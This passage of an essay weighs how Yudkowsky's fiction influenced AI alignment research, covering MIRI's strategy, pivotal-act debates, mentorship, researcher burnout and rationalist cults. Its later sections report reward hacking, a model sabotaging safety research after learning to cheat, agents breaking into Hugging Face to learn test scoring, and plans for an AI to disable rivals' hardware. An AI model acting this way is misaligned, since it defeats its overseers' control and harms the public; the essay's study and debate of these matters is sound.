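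The complaint about a lack of independent thought is some evidence against the view that the stories filled the field with contrarians. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, said that newcomers tend to look for the official or "community-approved" way of getting involved. Another interviewee thought that many people defer to others without noticing. People who modeled themselves on Harry would surely seek less approval. But a reader may instead decide that somebody else is the hero and that her job is to help him, in which case the novel could have encouraged deference rather than independence.

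The eight who complained of insularity come closer to the critics' view, though they described a closed group, not isolated individuals. Two of them said researchers share too much of their work only on LessWrong and a related forum, where it gets less peer review than it would in a journal. Two others thought the community's jargon puts off outsiders, and the interviewer lists "HPMOR" as an example of that jargon.

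Holly Elmore, the activist who has criticised pivotal acts, accused people in AI safety of persuading themselves that the best way to save the world was whatever work they found fun. Nanda's account of his own choice partly supports this, but the work he found fun was experimental, so her explanation doesn't imply a preference for theory.

Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, gave the interviewer a simpler explanation for all the theory. He said that when MIRI did much of its abstract work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. If he is right, what people worked on may have depended more on the year they entered the field than on the books they had read.

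### Mentors and first projects

Many newcomers now do their first alignment research in a programme where an experienced researcher supervises them. One of the best known is MATS, a full-time programme that runs twice a year. It was originally called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which helped set it up. People apply to work with particular mentors, who choose those they think can do the research. Participants then spend several months on a project, often with other participants, and try to produce something they can publish.

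An applicant's original reason for caring about AI has little bearing on most of this. People drawn in by Harry Potter fan fiction and by a university course can apply to the same mentor, and if both get in, they will learn the same methods. The mentor will also ask to see results long before three years are up, which addresses one of the critics' main fears, that a researcher will spend years alone on a mistake.

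The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* describes how Nanda supervised nine people at once through the programme, which led to a paper on small neural networks. By the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he had mentored about 50 people in four years. About seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies, and several others had important jobs in government or regulation. If HPMOR deserves even a small part of the credit for Nanda's career, it also played a small part in training dozens of people to do experiments in teams, and critics who count only the lone theorists among its readers would miss them.

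Mentors can teach theory as easily as empirical work. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes a mentorship programme that Hubinger, then still at MIRI, was running with help from the Stanford group. MIRI's summer fellowships had also given newcomers company and guidance, and several of the people in the table went through them. These programmes made research less solitary, but whether it became more empirical depended on the mentor.

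Harms says that his brother-in-law grew up on the spy series *Alias* and decided in high school to become a federal agent, but went into the technology industry because that was where the good jobs were. Harms concludes that fiction has a real influence, but that economics sometimes outweighs it. A novel may likewise lead someone to want to work on AI safety, while what she does there depends on the places available. When Turner became interested in 2017, he began with a reading list and had to find other researchers on his own. A graduate with the same interests in 2026 can apply to MATS. The critics' claim may therefore have been truer of people who finished HPMOR in 2012 than of those who finish it now.

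Mentoring may also worsen the problem of deference. *How to become an AI safety researcher* advises newcomers to find an experienced mentor and try to absorb how that person thinks, but also tells them that they don't need anyone's permission to pursue a good idea. A 23-year-old will find it hard to do both. People who learned from the same mentor are likely to share that mentor's blind spots, so, as with the unilateralist's curse, they gain less from checking one another's work. A scholar in such a group would benefit from also showing her drafts to another mentor's students.

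## Which alignment problems got worked on

Yudkowsky published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004, six years before the first chapter of HPMOR. He proposed that a superhuman AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Nobody at the time could build such a system or test a small version of it, so the proposal was theoretical. The novel therefore can't have started MIRI's theoretical work, though it may have brought people and money to it, or made those people slower to abandon it.

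MIRI (2024) has published its own account of how its main effort changed over the years. The table sets that account beside Yudkowsky's fiction.

| Years | MIRI's main effort | Yudkowsky's fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible | – |
| 2003–2006 | The alignment problem | – |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with reasoning and human extinction | "Three Worlds Collide" (2009); HPMOR begins (2010) |
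| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations | HPMOR ends (2015) |
| 2017–2020 | New alignment research with more engineering | – |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans | "Project Lawful" begins (2021) |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | – |

HPMOR began while MIRI was mostly building a community, three years before agent foundations became its main effort. That timing is consistent with the novel having helped to staff the programme. But LessWrong had already given MIRI an audience, and MIRI would probably have hired from it even if Yudkowsky had never written fiction.

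The ethos shows more clearly in how much MIRI took on. In a recorded talk from about 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI, his early name for an aligned one, and that his institute was that somebody, a claim Harry could have made to Hermione. But Yudkowsky had taken responsibility for the outcome ten years before he wrote the novel, and before he knew what the research problem was. The institute set out to build a superhuman AI in 2000, when he still believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In 2013 MIRI softened its mission statement to say that it would build such a system itself only if necessary.

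### The odds on a digit of pi

No computer could ever calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person asked to guess it would give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. Textbook probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. She should give one digit 100% and the other nine zero, even though she can't find out which digit it is.

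Any real AI would have limited time to think. An AI deciding whether to rewrite part of its own program, for example, may not have time to work out mathematically what the new program will do. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists this difficulty, called logical uncertainty, among the problems of modelling a world that has no sharp boundary between the agent and everything else.

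In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer, which they called logical induction. They imagined a market with shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement proves true, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are computer programs that must run in polynomial time, which roughly means fast enough to be practical. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not. Garrabrant's team required prices that no such trader can exploit.

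In the pi example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents a share for "this digit is a 7", for one distant digit after another. A very simple program can sell a share each time. It collects 20 cents on every sale and pays out $1 on about one in ten, so it gains 10 cents a share on average, or about $100 after a thousand digits. It could keep making money this way forever, so the market fails the test. To pass, the market has to lower its price to about 10 cents, which matches the answer the sensible person gave at the start. The team proved that a market can pass against all such traders at once and described a method for calculating its prices, though the method is far too slow to use.

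In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) says the progress in understanding mattered, rather than the algorithm. Researchers could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He calls this sort of progress "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He says that at ten he was as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he wasn't, because he could learn ideas that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought that alignment researchers in 2018 were still confused about words like "optimization".

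Soares also explains why the muddle might be dangerous. Evolution selected for genes that spread, and it produced people who use birth control. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score, and they could likewise end up with a system whose aims differ from the ones they trained it for. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI speaker says that the quickest route to powerful AI is probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, and that nobody who thought about safety from the start would design a system that way. In its first research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argued that theorists could immediately start work that would make safer designs easier later.

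Machine-learning researchers have often been unimpressed by Yudkowsky's approach. According to *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, they couldn't see how it was supposed to work in mathematics or in code, and some thought it too vague to disprove. The charge of vagueness doesn't apply to logical induction, which has exact definitions and a proof, but Soares agreed that people who build AI systems had no use for it.

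su3su2u1's complaint about Harry, that he thinks hard and then knows the answer, applies to agent foundations only in part. A mathematician who makes a mistake in a proof can expect a colleague to find it, so she has a check on her thinking that Harry lacks. No comparable check tells her whether her theorem has anything to do with the AI systems that people will eventually build. She might be right about every theorem for ten years and still have chosen the wrong problem.

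### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme, hoping to replace gradient descent with a new foundation for AI that people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI's annual spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $7.4 million in 2020.

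Soares announced in November 2018 that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He said MIRI was in a hurry and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations, and thought most scientists could wait for the finished version. He also warned that an insight into alignment might help somebody build a more powerful AI, as probability theory had helped people invent machine learning. Researchers who worried about this had been shying away from ideas before fully forming them, he wrote, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everybody had promised to keep the discussions private.

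Soares also remarked that isolated people have often done the early work in a science, and suggested that isolation may spare them from constantly translating new ideas into everybody else's language. This passage comes closer than any other in MIRI's strategy papers to the critics' picture of lone heroics, although he was defending private research by a team.

The unilateralist's curse supports part of the policy, since an organisation that holds results back by default is less likely to release a dangerous one. But outsiders can't correct work they never see, which Soares listed as a drawback, along with greater difficulty recruiting researchers and persuading donors that the work was worth funding. He expected the drawbacks to be substantial but still thought the policy would speed up the research.

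Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI never published the details, so outsiders can't tell either. If the theory was wrong, a sceptical outsider might have found the flaw in 2018 had the details been public.

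The failure doesn't settle whether agent foundations was worthwhile, because MIRI had continued that work separately. It kept most of its other research private too, but published some. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new mathematical model of agency, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Hubinger, then at MIRI, reviewed eleven proposals for aligning AI systems built by ordinary machine learning. In a discussion of MIRI (2025) and its fundraiser, an employee gave the personal view that agent foundations had clearly been worth it, and that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

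In its January 2024 account, MIRI admitted that humanity, MIRI included, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. It now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had changed their minds because they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much readier to listen than the leaders had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the message. In December, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in reply to a post by Roko (2024) that MIRI was doing "much less" alignment research than before.

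Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and wanted more empirical staff whose results could persuade regulators and AI companies. A commenter on the announcement also disagreed, but wanted more theory. The commenter guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and so thought their failure proved little. Similarly, physicists had spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it.

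MIRI's change of course counts against the idea that the ethos ties people to solitary theory. Someone who feels responsible for the outcome should drop a method that isn't working, even one she is good at, and MIRI's leaders gave up mathematics to meet with politicians. By October 2026 the meetings were going fairly well. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi, credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with convincing Representative Greg Casar of the danger, and quotes Soares on a meeting in Washington that about six members of Congress dropped in on. But any organisation might change course after a failure this complete, whatever its ethos.

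### One act to end the danger

The idea of a pivotal act is closer to Harry's ethos. In late 2017 MIRI (2017) explained why it thought the world might need one, working backwards from the future it wanted. It argued that people shouldn't settle humanity's long-term future in a hurry, so they need a stable period in which to think. They can't have one while anybody might build a catastrophic AI, so somebody has to end that danger first. MIRI thought this would take some powerful new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human range, do a few specific engineering tasks. Its developers should give it only the abilities those tasks required, because each extra ability would make it harder to align. They would also need a lead over their competitors and a thorough understanding of their system.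 MIRI hoped its research would provide some of that understanding.

The argument depends on the claim that building one safe AI isn't enough. Suppose a careful company succeeds but leaves everybody else alone, and each year there is a 10% chance that somebody else builds a catastrophic system. The chance that this happens within twenty years is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). The company's good behaviour doesn't change that number unless it affects the other projects.

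Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that nobody should expect to find a mild pivotal act, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other AI project in the world. His example of a strong enough act was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. One commenter in the *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discussion liked the idea of a pivotal act but, instead of sabotage, preferred to have an AGI make working copies of human brains, then run thousands of the best thinkers at high speed.

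#### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, objected to this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022. He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were quite serious about having an AI company shut down its rivals by force. He accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that stopping after one safe system would leave the danger in place, but denied that the company must therefore deal with its rivals itself. He argued that long before it had AGI, the company would probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential people who had doubted such systems were possible. Those people could then help to regulate everybody.

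Most of Critch's other objections concern what happens before anybody acts. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. They would get on badly with other organisations, and as the team grew they would begin to suspect one another. Staff who left would take the secret with them. Rivals who heard of it would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would hurry to finish first and take more risks. Critch objected to AI developers preparing a means of destroying computers in an emergency, though not to humanity having one.

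One reply in the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* was that the plan's bad side effects don't settle whether to adopt it, since it also has to be compared with the alternatives. Several people thought the alternatives were hopeless, and one wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter doubted the premise Critch had accepted, arguing that a safe AI with a head start might protect people without attacking anyone, for instance by producing vaccines quickly or deterring attacks. The 10% in the example would then shrink.

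In June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) suggested that many states and companies could each contribute part of a change big enough to make the world safe. Critch's simplified example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such things are.

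Yudkowsky's questions about the immune system are good, but MIRI has since moved towards Critch's side of the larger argument. MIRI wrote in 2024 that until recently it had put much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous ones, because an enforceable international agreement looked so difficult. It then found that officials would listen to evidence, as Critch had said they might, though it is still unknown whether they will act on it in time.

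#### Was it a takeover?

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, was harsher in a 2026 interview on Liron Shapira's programme *Doom Debates*. She said that Yudkowsky had wanted his team at MIRI to build an AI and carry out a pivotal act with it, and that this "would have been the coup". She added that he had never asked himself whether he had any right to do it. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to succeeding. He also thought that "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" already allowed for consent, since the AI would be acting on what humanity would want.

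Consenting to a particular AI is different from agreeing with what it does. A surgeon who correctly predicts that her patient would want an operation still has to ask him. MIRI's 2017 plan partly supports Elmore. It lists the qualities an organisation would need to be fit to build such a system, including tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, but permission from a government or the public is not on the list. In MIRI's favour, the plan also warns that rushing to impose an idea of the best future will probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. It leaves open who should build the system, and mentions a large multinational collaboration as one possibility.

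People on LessWrong had raised related doubts much earlier. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) asked how one team could expect to answer so many philosophical problems correctly, given how past attempts had gone. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, returned to the subject in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, where he argues that the plan to build Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew in 2013. A commenter replied that any other project to build such an AI would have the same faults, because its staff would also end up in a position to seize power and would also expose everyone to a risk that most people don't want to take.

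The plan for a pivotal act resembles Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide", in which officers blow up a star system without asking anyone's permission. But he also wrote the arguments for pivotal acts, so the resemblance may only show that he used the same idea in both. A reader who came to favour pivotal acts through the stories, without having read his essays, would be better evidence that the fiction had an influence.

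### Learning from real models

In 2016, the same year as the logical induction paper, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They described problems that researchers could already study in small systems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. Switching off the camera is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Researchers can reproduce reward hacking in a simple system, change the training and test it again.

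MIRI respected Paul Christiano, one of the authors. It ran a workshop on his research in 2017, and the following year Soares named him as someone outside MIRI who was working directly on the central problem. In June 2022, Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI might well cause a catastrophe, but he accused Yudkowsky of confusing two claims: that people must succeed the first time they build an AI powerful enough to take over, which may be true, and that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures with weaker systems beforehand, which doesn't follow. Christiano also called pivotal acts misguided, arguing that aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by helping with alignment research and by showing people convincing evidence of the risk.

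Recent experiments have directly tested some of the theorists' fears. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. About 20% of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to code were then malicious or otherwise alarming. That November, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of trials. They largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

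In both results, training for one thing produced something nobody had asked for, which resembles the worry Soares illustrated with evolution and birth control. The theorists can claim to have predicted this kind of trouble, though the experimenters can answer that nobody would have found the remedy just by thinking about it. Reward hacking has since caused problems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

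Most alignment researchers now do empirical work. Stephen McAleese, who keeps a rough count of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. MIRI had once planned to level off at 13 to 17 research staff. Even if all 17 had been theorists, they would have made up less than 3% of the 600. Other theorists, such as Wentworth, work elsewhere, but theory would still be a small part of the field unless there were a great many of them. So if the fiction did push people towards theory, its effect on the field must have been greatest before about 2016, when a few dozen people could make up most of it.

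Experimenters can be as worried about the future as theorists. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Christiano went on a podcast in late 2026 to warn how quickly superhuman AI researchers might arrive.

### Other reasons for the early theory

If the ethos of the stories drew people towards theory, readers should choose theory more often than non-readers with the same training, offers and year of entry into the field. Nobody has made that comparison. Other explanations for the early work on theory make different predictions, some of which are easier to check.

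Hubinger's explanation, that there were no capable models to experiment on, implies that researchers would have moved to experiments as models improved, whatever they had read. Most of the careers in the previous section fit that, including Turner's. The explanation is also a very good fit for 2004, when Yudkowsky could not have learned much about superhuman AI from any experiment. It fits MIRI after 2016 less well. "Concrete Problems" had by then described plenty to test, but MIRI was looking for an alternative to the methods used to build the models of the time.

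Money was also short, and theory costs less than experiments, which may need thousands of chips. If money was the constraint, expensive work should have started when donations arrived. That is roughly what happened in 2017, and Soares named MIRI's improved finances as one reason it could try new directions. If funding shaped the research, a few donors had a lot of influence. In 2017 one gift of $1.01 million and a $1.25 million grant from Open Philanthropy made up over 70% of the $3.16 million that MIRI had raised by the time of its winter appeal. In 2020 Open Philanthropy alone provided more than two-thirds of the support that MIRI reported. The fiction could therefore have affected which problems got worked on by influencing a major donor, even if it influenced no researchers.

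MIRI's choice of recruits may also explain some of the theory. Soares wrote that before the new programme, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. Many of his colleagues had studied physics, and the programmers among them tended to like formal logic. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) describes MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce, so people with these tastes had few other places to do it. If training decides what people work on, mathematicians who never opened HPMOR should have chosen theory as often as those who loved it, and engineers who loved it should have kept building things. Nanda, a pure mathematician who had read the book, became an experimenter, which neither training nor the book neatly explains. Recruitment also isn't fully separate from the fiction, because the people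 who gave the book to olympiad contestants helped choose who joined the pool of recruits.

The belief that there would be only one try explains the most about MIRI. A commenter in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* compared the situation to a mathematics problem that you have one chance to get right, while racing people working on an easier one. Yudkowsky still holds this belief. Shapira (2026), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*, discusses Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay on the curse of "oneshotness". Someone with this belief sees little use in experiments on weak models, even if those models improve, because the strong one may behave differently and nobody will be able to correct it. If she then loses faith in theory, she has no reason to turn to experiments, and will instead try to stop people from building the strong model. MIRI's leaders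 did almost exactly that between 2020 and 2024, and Harry's speech to Hermione would not have led anyone to predict it.

A reader could have picked up this belief by following the links from HPMOR to Yudkowsky's essays. The novel would then have influenced her research by leading her to an argument, and she would have reached the same conclusion if a friend had sent her the essays. MATS could help separate these possibilities by asking applicants, before they choose mentors, whether they have read the novel, whether they have read the essays, and whether they expect only one try. Suppose that 15% of HPMOR's readers and 10% of other applicants with similar degrees ranked a theorist as their first choice of mentor. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. If the gap disappeared among applicants who gave the same answer about having only one try, the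 argument would explain it better than the novel's hero would.

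## Urgency, strain and group life

People in ordinary jobs can usually tell when they have done enough for the day, but Harry's standard sets no such point because only the outcome counts. Suppose an alignment researcher believes that each extra hour of her work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, by her estimate an hour of work saves eight lives on average, so a four-hour evening with friends means 32 fewer lives saved. Doubting the plan also takes time, as does keeping a promise or obeying a rule that slows her down. Critics think that people who reason this way wear themselves out, stop listening to their doubts, and eventually excuse things they would once have refused to do.

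The calculation leaves out the effects of never taking an evening off. A researcher who works 60 hours a week and quits after two years has put in about 6,000 hours. One who works 40 hours a week for ten years has put in about 20,000, and has probably made fewer mistakes. Someone who cares only about the outcome should therefore rest. She should also distrust the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody could check. But exhausted and frightened people are bad at noticing such errors, so the ethos might do harm even though its logic doesn't require it.

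### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is one of the most detailed accounts of this kind of strain. Taylor, who worked on logical induction with Garrabrant, had turned down a job at Google in 2015 for a lower-paid one at MIRI. She enjoyed the research and made many of her friends through it. But over time she took on more and more "responsibility" (her quotation marks). She kept noting ways other people weren't up to solving alignment, and concluded that it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem".

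Around 2017 the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI much sooner than they had before. MIRI was also becoming secretive and told its researchers not to ask one another about their work. When Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that open discussion would bring it sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, she must think she reasoned better than he did.

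In October 2017 she had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs while trying to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she lay catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt the people around her. She asks whether this is surprising, given that she had spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy the world.

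Her account closely fits the mechanism the critics describe, but the subject of a delusion is poor evidence of its cause. People who become psychotic usually build their delusions from what was already on their minds, so an alignment researcher might well believe she had ended the world even if drugs or an underlying illness had caused her psychosis. Taylor also says at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR entered psychiatric institutions. Nobody has established how many people belonged to that circle, so we can't calculate a rate.

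Taylor felt responsible for the whole outcome, but unlike Harry, who chooses his own plans, she doubted her right to disagree about how to reach it. She writes that MIRI probably wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgement against an organisation's. The sociologist Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that work is most stressful when the demands are heavy and the worker has little control, and her position sounds like an extreme case.

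#### Disputes about what happened

Scott Alexander, by then a psychiatrist, wrote the most influential reply in a comment under the essay. He said that most and perhaps all of the people who had become psychotic were connected with the Zizians, a group described below, or with Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI. He thought Vassar's circle had taught people to see society as hopelessly corrupt and urged them to take psychedelics. Alexander admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. After Vassar disputed the account, Alexander added that he and Vassar agreed only that there had been a group of related cases around 2017 in one part of the community. He still suspected that Vassar's ideas had unintentionally contributed.

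Taylor answered that Alexander was being inconsistent. Staff at Leverage Research, an independent group that studied psychology, had come to believe that people could plant harmful mental processes in one another. Alexander found that absurd, yet he seemed to think that talking to Vassar could help drive someone mad. Alexander conceded the inconsistency and said he would rather live with it than settle the question too early. Readers mostly sided with him, though few of them can have known what happened. Taylor reports in her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that her essay's score dropped from over 200 to 61 while his comment rose to 382.

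Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him. She recalled him saying that "we" must carry out a plan to save the world. He had meant humanity, and had offered the plan as an example without much confidence in it. The misunderstanding may explain some of her burden, since an employee who thinks the job is MIRI's when her boss means it is humanity's will see her share of the work as much larger than he does.

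Former and current staff disagreed about the rest. A pseudonymous commenter described people at CFAR drifting away from outsiders and looking down on them. Another, who had also worked there, replied that friendships outside the community had only grown stronger in those years. Both could be right, since CFAR's staff didn't all work on the same things or at the same time. Taylor was wary of blaming anyone. She thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees too, and doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

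### Blaming Harry's idea by name

Taylor's essay describes a sense of total responsibility but does not trace it to the novel. Commenters later made the connection under *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango), a collection of resources for people distressed about AI. They discussed her very bad experience with heroic responsibility itself and a passage in which Harry tells McGonagall that he is responsible for what happened to Hermione.

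The Berkeley commenter who distinguished causing a mess from cleaning it up was replying to her. He thought his version of the idea wouldn't lead anyone to false beliefs about supernatural powers. He warned that taking responsibility for civilisation's survival would be unpleasant, because anyone who did so would probably fail. But he didn't count failure as wrongdoing, and he thought a person who had done the job badly might have good reason to give it up. Harry's speech to Hermione includes neither of these allowances, which would have relieved much of the pressure on Taylor.

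The participant who argued that failing to prevent a disaster can turn into causing it was trying to imagine what had gone wrong for Taylor. The habit of treating the two alike extends even to events a person had never thought about beforehand. Someone who can't stop will find new faults as long as she keeps looking. Taylor was also losing sleep and taking drugs.

Not everyone in the field accepts the picture of researchers as heroes. In a separate LessWrong discussion about whether overstressed people should step back from alignment, one writer called this picture "a beautiful and intoxicating fantasy" that could corrupt people's judgement because they would want to keep believing it. He thought many effective altruists felt they had to save the world alone. He didn't deny that they had some responsibility, but he thought being consumed by it did no good.

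### How small groups went wrong

Taylor describes one person's breakdown. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, asks why the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan spoke to ten people who had been involved with such groups, including Leverage and Black Lotus (a Burning Man camp), and to others who remembered the community's early days. Some were Brennan's friends or former partners, which probably made them more candid and also made Brennan less detached.

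Brennan begins with the Sequences, which seem to promise readers that they can learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite that decides humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many who ended up in harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay rent in the San Francisco Bay Area. They found that the ordinary community didn't offer to transform them, so they were open to anyone who did. People with nowhere else to live also find it harder to leave such a group.

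Most of the people Brennan interviewed insisted that beliefs had caused the harm, not merely isolation or a manipulative leader. Rationalists admire people who act on everything their beliefs imply ("taking ideas seriously") and who pursue their goals even by unusual methods ("agency"). Someone who does both on the basis of a false theory can do a lot of harm. At Leverage, for example, researchers tried to state their "real" beliefs aloud. A person who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, and then end the relationship. Some of the staff later came to believe in "demons", which had begun as a metaphor for mental processes they thought people could pass to one another. Rival factions attacked each other with occult rituals.

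Brennan also found people giving up their independence while believing they were thinking for themselves. Taylor, whom Brennan quotes, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." A person who distrusts both experts and her own ability will look for somebody wiser, and then has no good way to tell whether that person is wrong.

Very large stakes can justify almost any sacrifice, including one that benefits somebody else. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that any amount of their time or money was therefore worth spending on his recovery. In AI safety, people who believed extinction was near but lacked the skills to prevent it sometimes spent their days discussing their own psychological faults, hoping to become useful. Small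 matters took on enormous importance, and one person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip.

Brennan mentions HPMOR only in this part of the essay. Brennan writes that early rationalist writing, including the novel and the Sequences, emphasised a lone hero defying an uncaring world, whereas the real work involves paperwork and small changes to code. In Brennan's account, most rationalists adjust to that, but some want to do something as grand as the danger they fear. This supports the critics, but the long essay discusses many other causes, and Brennan doesn't quote anyone who learned the attitude from the book.

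One of Brennan's cases shows that urgency needn't end badly. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did learn, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. He thinks nobody could live that way forever. He was as vulnerable as many people in the harmful groups and believed in the cause just as much, but unlike them he had a task at which he could plainly succeed or fail, and housemates who helped him with it.

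Brennan saw the same difference at Leverage, where the more practical teams, such as one that worked on a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, and the worst teams were those whose members analysed one another for hours. CFAR was also intensely interested in psychology, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. If Brennan is right, a person with a guilty conscience is safer with practical work to do than without it. Ten interviews can't establish that, especially since people in healthy groups have less reason to talk to a journalist about cults. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their troubles just make better stories.

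### The Zizians

The best-known of these groups is also the least representative of the wider community. New Humanist reports that the Zizians, followers of a blogger called Ziz LaSota, have never numbered more than a dozen. Reporters have linked the group to between six and eight deaths. One of the dead was Curtis Lind, a California landlord who was killed in January 2025 before he could testify about an earlier attempt on his life. Three days later, a border patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shooting in Vermont.

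No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the deaths. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she would represent herself in a federal gun case. She has pleaded not guilty and could get up to 15 years in prison, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. Prosecutors charged another member, Michelle Zajko, in June 2026 over the killing of her parents, and a separate Maryland state case against LaSota stopped in August. Both details come from Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article for a partisan right-wing site.

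New Humanist mentions HPMOR only as something LaSota read on her way into the movement. It attributes the violence to isolation and to the members' habit of living by ideas that other rationalists treated as thought experiments. Brennan blames a version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which members should always escalate when threatened. This policy can deter threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back, but only if the other side knows about it. A landlord or a border agent who has never heard of it won't be deterred, and the policy then commits the member to a fight that both may lose.

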